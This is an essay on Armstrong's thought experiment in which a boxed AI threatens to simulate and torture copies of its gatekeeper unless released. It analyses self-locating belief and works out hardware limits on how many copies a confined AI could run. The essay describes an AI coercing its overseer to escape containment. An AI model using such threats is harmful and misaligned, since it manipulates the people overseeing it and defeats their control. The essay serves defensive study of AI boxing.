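# How many copies of a person could a confined AI run? Bounds from known hardware and computing power

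## How does a confined AI's threat to simulate its gatekeeper work?

An AI box is a setup that cuts a powerful AI off from the world except for a narrow channel, usually a text terminal, through which it talks with a human gatekeeper who decides whether to release it. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI risk, lists two difficulties: preventing the AI from acting on the world directly, and keeping it from talking its way out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin both explored the second by playing the confined AI in text chats against human gatekeepers. Each persuaded gatekeepers to release him in many of his games but not all. Yudkowsky played five games, in which the gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, and Corwin played 26 with no time limit.

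On 2 February 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a short thought experiment to the same forum under the title "The AI in a box boxes you". A gatekeeper named Dave has decided not to release the AI and is about to leave. The AI tells him that unless he frees it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years, meaning years as the copy experiences them, however long the machine takes to compute them. While Dave thinks this over, the AI adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and live through the same five minutes, and that it will torture only the copies who refuse to let it out. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

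Without the added detail, the threat appeals to Dave's concern for other beings, and he can ignore it if he does not care about his copies. With it, he has to consider that he may be one of the copies, in which case he would be tortured himself. In *Back to the Future*, an essay on whether future AIs could relieve past suffering, Turchin calls this a known way of attacking the operator of an AI box. The operator could know every impersonal fact about the room, the machine and the copies and still doubt whether he is the original or a copy.

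### The conversation is cheap and the torture is expensive

The AI claims that copies of the gatekeeper exist, or will exist, who experience the conversation exactly as she does, and that it will torture any who refuse to release it. Making these two claims true would take vastly different amounts of computing.

Five minutes is 300 subjective seconds, so a million copies of the conversation come to 300 million subjective seconds, or about nine and a half simulated years. Torturing a million copies for a thousand years each would take a billion subjective years, as one commenter under Armstrong's post worked out. A thousand years is about 31.6 billion seconds, so torturing a single copy for the full term takes as much simulated time as running the five-minute conversation for about 105 million copies.

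Only the first claim bears on whether the gatekeeper is a copy. An AI with enough hardware for the conversations but far too little for the punishments could still make her unsure whether she is in a simulation, and it could then shorten the punishment. An hour of torture takes twelve times as much simulated time as the conversation, which is still far less than a thousand years. A gatekeeper who proves that the machine could never deliver the thousand years has shown that the AI exaggerated, but she may still be a copy.

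The punishment claim is also weak because torture gains the AI nothing once the gatekeeper has refused. Several commenters thought the AI would do better to spend the processor time planning its next attempt. Others answered that it might have committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat, or might escape some other way and do the torturing later on whatever machines it acquired. The existence claim doesn't depend on the AI following through later, because it influences the gatekeeper as soon as the gatekeeper believes the copies exist.

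### Why the gatekeeper cannot simply trust her memories

Dave's memories of his childhood, his job and walking into the room don't prove that he is the original, because a copy would have them too. The standard argument that this should make him doubt he is the original comes from the philosopher Elga's paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2004), which predates Armstrong's post.

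In Elga's thought experiment, Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to him that it has created a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, including the experience of reading this message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages. Armstrong, in an edit to his post, likewise asked readers to consider an AI whose design guarantees that it is trustworthy. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he ought to surrender.

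This conclusion rests on INDIFFERENCE, Elga's rule that similar predicaments deserve equal credence, meaning an equal degree of belief between 0 and 1. A predicament, or "centered world", is a complete way the world might be, together with a marked person and a marked time. Two predicaments are similar when they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside.

Without the same-world condition, the rule would absurdly require a person to think it as likely as not that she is a lone brain in a vat in a different universe, merely because that brain would have the same experiences. Elga rejects that outright. With the condition, the rule applies only to someone who already believes that her own world contains duplicates of her.

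Elga uses a coin toss to argue that someone who may be a duplicate should divide his belief equally between being the original and being the duplicate, rather than merely have some doubt. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), or tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe.

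1. His credence in heads should be 10%, since he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the coin had no bearing on the duplication.
3. It should also stay at 10% if he learns only that either HA or TD is the case.

Claims 2 and 3 together give

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)],

so P(TA) = P(TD). Tails has 90% in all, so each gets 45%. Claim 2 then fixes P(HA) at 5%, because 5 is a tenth of 5 + 45, and the remaining 5% goes to HD. Al's credence that he is Al is 5% + 45%, which is one half.

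The argument depends on the third claim, which Elga defends with a variant. Suppose the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either HA or TD is the case. If he trusts his memories of being Al, he must conclude that the coin landed heads. But he would conclude this whichever way it landed, and Al could have predicted that the night before, when he knew that tails was nine times as likely. Elga infers that the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%.

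Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to this indifference principle and to indifference principles in general. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the step from the variant case is circular. Assuming the principle for now lets us test a reply based on hardware against the AI's threat at its strongest.

The duplicates do not have to exist at the same time. Another of Elga's characters, O'Leary, spends the night locked in the trunk of his car and wakes briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first waking by the second. Each time he wakes, he should think it equally likely to be 1:00 or 2:00. Similarly, a person threatened by Armstrong's AI cannot rule out being a copy just because the AI speaks of copying him in the future tense. One commenter argued that he could, since an AI still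 waiting for an answer has made no copies yet. But a copy that the AI ran next week, reliving the conversation from the start, would hear the same threat and could reason the same way, so the argument is sound only if no copies ever run.

### From one copy to a million

Elga's argument covers more than two candidates. In an appendix he applies the coin argument to any pair of similar predicaments, on the supposition that one of the two is the true one, and shows that each member of the pair deserves the same credence as the other. Suppose then that the gatekeeper is certain that there are N faithful copies of her, simulations so detailed that none could tell itself apart from her. With the original that makes N + 1 candidates. Each pair is equal, so all are equal, and the credences must add up to 1, so each candidate gets 1/(N + 1). The N copies together get

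P(copy) = N / (N + 1).

Turchin illustrates the same arithmetic with 100 identical people in closed boxes. On the outside, 99 of the boxes are painted red and one is green, so each person should be 99% confident that his own box is red.

| Number of copies, N | Credence of being a copy | Credence of being the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

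The first copy raises the gatekeeper's estimated probability of being a copy by fifty percentage points, the second by about seventeen, and the tenth by less than one. The eleventh through the millionth together add only nine points. On the question "am I probably a copy?", Armstrong's "several million" copies would therefore be only slightly more persuasive than ten.

The number of copies matters more for the last column. Going from ten copies to a million cuts the gatekeeper's credence that she is the original by a factor of about 90,000, and only the original can let anything out into the real world. The number also matters when somebody else is making copies. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by stocking his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in his own subjective state and each due for torture if it surrendered. The Defense Force could have countered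 with thousands and Dr. Evil with millions, and Elga did not like the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed that the gatekeeper win that race by resolving that any friendly superintelligence she later builds will simulate vast numbers of gatekeepers in her position and reward those who refuse. The commenter assumed that the confined AI has only the computing power that fits in a box about a metre across, so the friendly copies would far outnumber its own.

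These figures all assume the gatekeeper is certain that the copies exist. INDIFFERENCE does not tell her how much to believe the AI, because a world with copies and a world without them are different possible worlds. If her credence in the AI's claim is q, and thinking about her own position does not change q, her credence that she is a copy is qN/(N + 1). If q is 1%, this is 0.91% for ten copies and just under 1% for a million, so it depends far more on how much she believes the AI than on how many copies it claims to run.

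A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who would be in one's own state if it were true. The formula then becomes qN/(qN + 1), and the same 1% becomes 9% for ten copies and 99.99% for a million. A gatekeeper who reasons this way cannot rely on disbelief alone and needs independent grounds for thinking that N is small.

### The reply from hardware

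Some of the first readers of Armstrong's post thought they had grounds to doubt the AI's threat. One doubted that a strong AI would have the processing power to simulate a human near-perfectly, millions of times over and at great speed, before anyone had let it out. Another thought the computation too intense for the first AI, running on hardware that humans had made. A third argued that quantum mechanics limited how much the machine could compute before he shut it down, and a fourth asked why anyone had given a confined AI such extraordinary resources. None of them estimated how much computation a single copy would take, so their doubt remained a hunch about orders of magnitude.

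Not everyone thought this a fair answer. One reader complained that such replies dodge the thought experiment, which can always stipulate a bigger computer. As a point about the philosophical puzzle, that is right. A gatekeeper in front of an actual machine is in another position, because the machine has a specification and she may know it. Her reply, with the question that tests each step, goes like this:

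1. She knows the hardware budget: the processing rate, memory, power and running time that the AI has had. (Which machines, and which stretch of time, does that budget have to cover? And can she rely on what she knows if she may herself be a copy, reading simulated meters?)
2. A faithful copy of her needs at least some minimum amount of computation and memory. (What is that minimum? Would a much cheaper, coarser model of her do instead?)
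3. The minimum applies to each copy separately, so that a hundred copies cost a hundred times as much as one. (Can compression or shared computation break this proportion?)
4. So the number of copies cannot exceed the budget divided by the minimum. That quotient is the cap. (How large is it for real machines?)
5. If the cap is low enough, she can be confident that she is the original, and the threat gives her no reason to release the AI. (How low is low enough, and would she do better to refuse all such threats whatever the cap?)

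The table above shows that the fifth step is sensitive to the estimate of how much computing power a copy needs. If the cap is half a copy, the AI can run none, so the gatekeeper's credence that she is a copy is zero. If the cap is ten, her credence can be as high as 91%. A twentyfold error in the estimate is enough to change the cap from half a copy to ten.

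## What does one faithful copy of a person need in computation and memory?

An upper limit on the number of copies needs a lower limit on the cost of one. The cap is B/c, where B is the machine's budget and c is the least that any program could spend on a faithful copy. But most published figures for the computing power of a human brain are not estimates of c. They are estimates of an amount, E, that would be enough. If E is enough, then c is E or less, and so

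B/c ≥ B/E.

A gatekeeper who divides her budget by E therefore gets a number of copies that the machine could run if the AI had the right software. The cap she needs may be far higher. Suppose her machine performs 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run a copy in real time. The machine can then run a thousand copies at once. If a better program needed only 10^12 FLOP/s, the machine could run a million, and knowing that 10^15 is enough doesn't rule out such a program.

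A copy that needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run in real time needs 10^15 FLOP for each subjective second, however long the machine takes to compute it. The five-minute conversation in Armstrong's threat needs 300 times as much, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

### The standard estimate

The figure that people most often cite comes from a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when AI systems would match people at various tasks. Its author, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

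- In the mechanistic method he estimated how much arithmetic it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance at tasks.
- In the functional method he took a part of the brain whose work artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scaled their cost up to the whole brain.
- In the limit method he used the brain's energy supply, together with Landauer's principle (the physical law that erasing one bit of information costs a minimum of energy), to set a ceiling on the FLOP/s required.
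- In the communication method, which he treats only briefly, he used the rate at which the brain moves information around as evidence of how much it computes.

He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, and finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. Multiplying three estimates gives the same range. The first is that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The second is that neurons fire between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. The third is that computing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

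The limit method gives a much higher figure. A brain uses about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP's worth of brain activity erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, though he finds related ones persuasive.

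He thinks it "more likely than not" that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain at tasks if it had suitable software, which he warns could be very difficult to produce. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative, because he is not a neuroscientist and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also suspects that the experts he interviewed leaned towards low figures. That bias is acceptable to a gatekeeper, because a low estimate of the computation each copy needs gives a high upper bound on the number of copies.

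Both conclusions are upper bounds on the minimum computation needed. If 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, as Carlsmith estimates, then the minimum is probably no higher than that, and a gatekeeper who uses 10^15 as her lower limit has probably set it too high.

Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is strictly required. Finding one method that works with that amount shows that it is enough, but showing that it is required means ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. The most efficient method need not resemble the brain's or that of present AI systems. In the extreme case, a computer could store a response to every possible input in a giant lookup table and do hardly any arithmetic. Carlsmith excludes this case by assuming that memory is adequate but not absurdly abundant. A gatekeeper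 who knows how much memory the machine has can exclude it too, but a minimum in FLOP/s then holds only together with a limit on memory.

Carlsmith also had a different question from hers, which was how much computation it takes to perform cognitive tasks as well as a human brain does. A system could do that without copying any particular person, but a faithful copy must have one woman's memories and her experience of sitting in that room.

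If a copy can do everything the person can do, it needs at least as much computation as the least demanding program that matches her performance. A proven minimum for matching her performance would therefore also be a minimum for copying her. But an amount that is enough to match her performance may not be enough to copy her, because a program might use less computation to match her abilities without reproducing her. So 10^15 FLOP/s is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the computation a faithful copy needs.

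Carlsmith offered 10^15 as an amount that was probably enough, but it is easy to mistake this for the amount needed when later works cite the number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure but describes it as the amount "needed to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way".

### How much biological detail a copy has to include

The gatekeeper can get a lower limit if she assumes that a faithful copy must reproduce the workings of her brain down to some level of detail. Programs that skip that level then don't count as faithful copies, however little computation and memory they use, so she only has to find how much is needed to include it. But nobody knows which level to choose.

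In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the hardware requirements for brain emulation radically uncertain. They use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. An earlier roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) put the computing demands of a human brain between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s, and the storage between 5 × 10^15 bits (about 600 terabytes) and about 10^28 bits.

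Simulating individual atoms is the most detailed option. Such simulations typically cover billionths of a second or less, or a few microseconds on high-performance hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time, so they work out two scenarios that are more practical.

The simpler scenario uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron's state is a single number, its voltage, which rises as signals arrive and leaks away in between. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A synapse responds to each signal with a current pulse of fixed shape. One such neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, so the 86 billion neurons in a human brain take between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting synapses.

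The more complex scenario divides each neuron into five connected segments, so that its branches can process some inputs locally. Each segment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell membrane. These equations take from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond for each segment. At a thousand, simulating all the neurons of a human brain takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The synapses in this scenario also weaken with use and recover over periods of up to a few seconds.

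In both scenarios the synapses can need more computation than the neurons, and how much they need depends heavily on how the program handles them. The usual method updates every synapse at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses, that is 10^18 updates per second, or 10^19 FLOP/s at ten FLOP per update. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, that is 10^14 updates per second, ten thousand times fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a smaller reduction for the whole simulation, perhaps a few orders of magnitude, because neurons still need continuous updating and the program has to keep track of the events.

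The event-driven program computes the same model with the same biological detail. A gatekeeper who had assumed that a copy at this level needs 10^19 FLOP/s would have set her cap on the number of copies far too low, and would not have known until somebody wrote the better program. It is safer to count the events that any program at this level has to register. If every signal has to have some effect at its synapse, and each effect takes at least one operation, then 10^14 synapses and neurons that fire once every ten seconds give a floor of 10^13 FLOP/s, which is also the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

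Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that running a human brain in these scenarios would take a very large cluster of chips, but no larger than Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. They put Colossus's theoretical speed at over 10^20 FLOP/s. That figure is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and the same chips are far slower on the 64-bit numbers that supercomputer rankings use. A gatekeeper has to check that the computation a copy needs and the speed on her machine's specification sheet are measured in the same kind of operation.

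Even the more complex scenario may leave out too much. It omits neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It also omits long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so the emulation could not form new memories.

Being unable to form new memories matters even in a five-minute conversation. At the end, the gatekeeper can recall how the AI opened its threat, and a faithful copy would have to recall it too. The short-term changes that the scenario includes fade within seconds. Continuing activity among the neurons might preserve some of the conversation, but a copy that had forgotten the AI's opening words by the time it answered would not be having the gatekeeper's experience.

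Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that a copy could deviate from the person's brain by any amount smaller than the brain's own noise, meaning how much its activity varies when the same situation recurs. Researchers already apply a related test to the larval zebrafish, in which models receive ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons and have to predict the next thirty seconds. No method records every neuron in a human brain, so nobody can run such a test on one or yet confirm that any level of detail is enough to reproduce a person.

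### Why memory matters as much as speed

Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. A signal at a synapse needs very little arithmetic, but the processor has to fetch the synapse's data from memory and often send the result to another chip. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. From Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine in 2004, to the recent American supercomputer El Capitan, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity 540-fold.

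In his estimates, Carlsmith assumes enough memory and communication to keep the processors busy. He warns that his figures do not directly show which actual computers could match a brain.

The memory needed depends on the number of synapses and how much a program has to store for each. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, assume the human brain has 10^15 synapses and estimate that storing their strengths alone would take roughly one petabyte (a million gigabytes), or about one byte per synapse. Other simulations use 10^14 synapses, which would take 100 terabytes at one byte each.

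More realistic synapse models need several numbers per synapse. Ten 32-bit numbers for each of 10^14 synapses take four petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the five-segment scenario to need a cluster close in capability to Colossus. Its 100,000 processors have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, or eight petabytes in total.

A much smaller simulation shows the trade-off between memory and communication. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, at 22.7 times real time. They used chips that keep memory beside each processing core. The model needed four chips to fit because the program stored the target, strength and delay of each synapse individually. When they spread it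 over eight chips, it reached at most 15.6 times real time.

Schöfmann and colleagues also measured energy use, at 13 billionths of a joule for each signal delivered to a synapse. The neurons in their model fired about 3.2 times a second. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would use about 4 million joules per subjective second, or 4 megawatts in real time, compared with 20 watts for a living brain. A real machine of this type would probably use more, because the extrapolation leaves out the extra traffic among the many chips a whole brain would need. But the measurement comes from one efficient system, and a better chip could use less.

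Memory limits how many copies the machine can hold at once, while total computation limits how many it can run altogether. The gatekeeper's copies need not exist at the same time, so an AI short of memory could run them one after another. If even a single copy doesn't fit in memory, the AI might still run it much more slowly by keeping part of it in slower storage.

### A simulation on the scale of a human brain

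*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion (10^14) synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so a gatekeeper who based her estimate on peak speed would overstate what this program could deliver by a factor of about 90, which is an error on the safe side.

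The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to run. Each node has 576 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 2.65 petabytes, or at most about 27 bytes per synapse.

The computation needed per subjective second is harder to get from this work. The main computing phase of the runs took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, which at the sustained rate of 24.44 PFlop/s comes to about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. But Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity those runs covered. A subjective second would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP if they covered one second, and 7 × 10^17 if they covered a hundred. The sustained rate therefore should not be treated as the speed needed to run a brain in real time.

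Run times are available for an earlier model of similar scale, which had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

CerebroSim does not simulate any particular person. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block holds and how strongly the blocks connect. A block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons on average. The program connects neurons at random within those constraints and draws each connection's strength and delay from a normal distribution. The connections stay fixed for the whole run. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they judged the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters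 across a whole brain. They also acknowledge that the output of simulations like theirs appears not to match the signals that brain scanners record.

What a person has learned presumably lies largely in the strengths of her synapses, and a model that draws those strengths at random contains none of it. Using her own values would not change the amount of computation much, since a program does the same sum for a strong synapse as for a weak one. It would take more memory, because her values would have to be stored. CerebroSim can regenerate synapses from a random seed instead of storing them, but only because a formula produces their values.

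So far, simulations built from the wiring of a real brain exist only for small animals. Wang and colleagues fitted the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 specialised chips, using simplified neurons and fixed connections. A human brain has between 2 million and 20 million times as many synapses, and nobody has mapped its wiring.

### Low, middle and high costs per copy

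A more detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex, which represents every neuron as a tree of interacting segments, needs a lot of computation. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. Feng and colleagues report that the same project simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses at an estimated 7.31 PFlop/s.

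If both speeds describe the same run, simulating one second of mouse cortex takes about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Scaling by the number of synapses gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP for one second of a human brain, and scaling by the number of neurons gives about 2 × 10^21. These estimates are rough because they rely partly on a blog post and treat a human brain as a very large mouse cortex. They are also based on a single program, and a better one might compute the same detail with fewer operations.

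The table gives the figures for one copy. The low row should be used to cap the number of copies because it is closest to a minimum, though it is a minimum only if a faithful copy has to register every signal at every synapse. The middle row is the standard estimate, which may be too high or too low for a copy of an individual. The high row is roughly what a very detailed copy would need with present methods. A gatekeeper who relied on it would be assuming that a faithful copy needs all that detail and that the AI can't compute it with fewer resources.

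| Cost per copy | FLOP per subjective second | FLOP for five minutes | Memory | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^13 | 3 × 10^15 | 0.1 petabytes | One operation per signal and one byte per synapse, for 10^14 synapses and neurons that fire once in ten seconds |
| Middle | 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 | 1 petabyte | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure; one byte for each of 10^15 synapses, as in Wang and colleagues |
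| High | 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 | 8 petabytes | The mouse-cortex run scaled up to a human brain; the memory of a cluster like Colossus |

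## How many copies fit within a known hardware budget?

The gatekeeper divides the machine's processing rate, memory, running time and power by the amount of each that one copy needs. Each division gives a limit on the number of copies. The AI can't exceed any of these limits, so the lowest one is the cap.

### Deriving the limits

Let F be the machine's processing rate in FLOP/s, and f the FLOP that one faithful copy needs per subjective second. A copy that keeps pace with the clock uses f of the machine's operations every second, so the number of copies that can run at once in real time is at most

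F / f.

Let M be the machine's memory and m the memory that one copy occupies while it runs. The number of copies in memory at any moment is at most

M / m.

Both formulas limit only simultaneous copies. The AI can also run copies one after another, and the gatekeeper has to count the earlier ones too. Over a period of T seconds the machine performs at most F × T operations. A run that covers t subjective seconds uses f × t of them, so the number of runs the AI can complete is at most

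(F × T) / (f × t).

If T and t are both five minutes, they cancel, which leaves F / f. Thirty days contain 8,640 five-minute periods, so the AI can complete 8,640 times as many five-minute runs in that time. The machine might run eight copies side by side in real time, or one after another at eight times real time. The count is the same because both use the same number of operations.

Memory restricts completed runs too, because a copy occupies its m bytes until its run ends. If a copy runs s times faster than real time, its run lasts t / s seconds, and memory for one copy can serve s × T / t runs in a row. The number of completed runs is therefore also at most

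(M / m) × (s × T / t).

An AI that is short of memory can compensate only by running each copy faster. The hardware limits this speed, s, because the parts of a simulated brain have to keep exchanging signals and the links between chips take time to carry them.

Power limits the processing rate F. If the hardware performs at most e FLOP per joule, a machine that draws P watts (joules per second) has F ≤ P × e. A gatekeeper who has never seen inside the box can still use this limit if she can read the electricity meter and knows how efficient the best available chips are.

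The AI chooses t, and shorter runs take less computation. It could complete five times as many runs by simulating only the last minute of a five-minute conversation. The total subjective time that the machine could have produced, F × T / f, does not depend on t. To keep the gatekeeper in doubt throughout the conversation, the AI has to spread that time over all 300 seconds.

### An eight-GPU server

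NVIDIA's DGX H100 server contains eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and weighs 130 kilograms. It is 90 centimetres deep, so it would fit in the box about a metre across that the commenter under Armstrong's post imagined.

NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for each H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. According to a footnote in the datasheet, this rate assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and is halved otherwise. Without sparsity, eight chips provide about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At the standard estimate of 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, the processors can run about eight copies in real time.

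The number of copies depends on which of the server's listed speeds is used. In 64-bit arithmetic each chip runs at 34 teraFLOPS, so the server runs at 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for about a quarter of a copy. The headline figure in NVIDIA's datasheet for the server is 32 petaFLOPS (3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s), enough for 32 copies, but it is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. A gatekeeper who used the 64-bit figure would conclude that the server can't run even one copy in real time, which would be wrong if the AI's program needed only 8-bit numbers. For a strict cap she should use the highest rate, which multiplies every processing limit below by four.

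Memory is much scarcer. The eight GPUs have 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes together, which is 0.64% of the 100 terabytes needed for a copy that uses one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. According to NVIDIA, the newer H200 version has 1,128 gigabytes and the later DGX B200 has 1,440, still less than 1.5% of a copy.

Memory runs short because an H100 has far more processing power, relative to its memory, than a copy needs. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for one copy, but holds less than a thousandth of that copy's data. Holding a single copy in GPU memory would take 1,250 H100s, whose processors could run about 1,250 copies, and buying more H100s doesn't change this ratio.

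Besides its GPU memory, the server has 2 terabytes of system memory, eight data disks of 3.84 terabytes each and two smaller disks for the operating system. The total, including GPU memory, is about 37 terabytes, or three bits for each of 10^14 synapses. So if a faithful copy needs a byte per synapse, and the server has no connection to outside storage, the AI can't store even one copy on it, and the cap is zero.

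### What it costs to fetch data from outside GPU memory

Suppose the server does have access to outside storage, and the AI keeps a 100-terabyte copy there and loads parts of it as needed. Whether the data comes from disk, system memory or the network, it reaches each H100 through a link that carries at most 128 gigabytes a second. The chip reads its own memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, 26 times faster. The eight links together carry about one terabyte a second, so passing the whole copy through the GPUs once takes about 100 seconds.

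How often the program needs the whole copy depends on how it handles synapses. If it updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, it needs the whole copy 10,000 times per subjective second. Each subjective second would then take about 11 days, and a five-minute conversation would take more than nine years.

An event-driven program fetches a synapse's data only when a signal arrives there. If neurons fire once every ten seconds, the program fetches data for a tenth of the synapses per subjective second, or 10 terabytes, which takes about ten seconds to transfer. The copy would run ten times slower than real time and finish the conversation in about 50 minutes. In 30 days the server could finish just under 900 such runs, or about 90 if neurons fire once a second.

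The network is slower than the links to the GPUs. The server's eight main network cards carry up to 400 gigabits a second each, or 400 gigabytes a second in all, which would reduce the 900 runs to about 350. Two further cards for storage would raise this somewhat.

These transfer figures assume that the program fetches the data separately for each run. Copies of one woman running in step would need many of the same bytes at the same time and could share them.

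A program can also recompute data instead of storing it. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early brain-scale simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. That was more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Like CerebroSim's random seed, this method works only if a formula can produce the synapses, and nobody has a formula for the synapses of one particular woman.

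### Running copies one after another

The server can perform 2.07 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. A five-minute run takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP at the standard estimate, so the AI could complete about 69,000 runs if memory were not a constraint. These runs would total 240 days of subjective time, or eight days per calendar day.

The same machine could run eight copies during the gatekeeper's own five minutes, or 69,000 copies of five minutes each over a month. In terms of computing power alone, an AI that had prepared for a month could therefore make a far more convincing threat than one that improvised. A month would still be too short to run Armstrong's "several million" copies, since one million would take about 14 months.

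Even if all eight GPUs ran a single copy at eight times real time, a thousand subjective years of punishment would take 125 years, and a million such punishments would take 125 million years. The AI can't have carried them out beforehand, because it promises to torture only the copies who refuse, and a copy can't refuse before it hears the threat. The punishments can run only while the machine is on, and the gatekeeper may be able to switch it off.

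The gatekeeper can therefore dismiss the claim of a thousand years on this machine, however much memory a copy needs. But the machine has enough processing power for the AI to have run tens of thousands of conversations, and only the memory limit rules that out.

The processors could also run a shorter punishment. If every copy refused and then suffered for an hour, each would run for 65 minutes of subjective time, and the server could finish about 5,300 copies in 30 days.

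### What the power meter adds

A gatekeeper who knows exactly which server she has can't learn anything new about its peak rate from its power draw. A power meter is useful if she doesn't know what is inside the box or wants to know how hard the machine has been working.

NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H100 and, on the same page, a heat output of 38,557 BTU an hour, which is 11.3 kilowatts. The two figures should match, because a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. A careful gatekeeper would use the larger figure or, better, measure the power draw herself. At 10.2 kilowatts and 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the server performs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

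If she knew only the wattage, she would have to assume the box held the most efficient chips available. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, puts present hardware at about 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10.2 kilowatts gives about 10^17 FLOP/s, which raises the real-time cap from eight copies to about 100.

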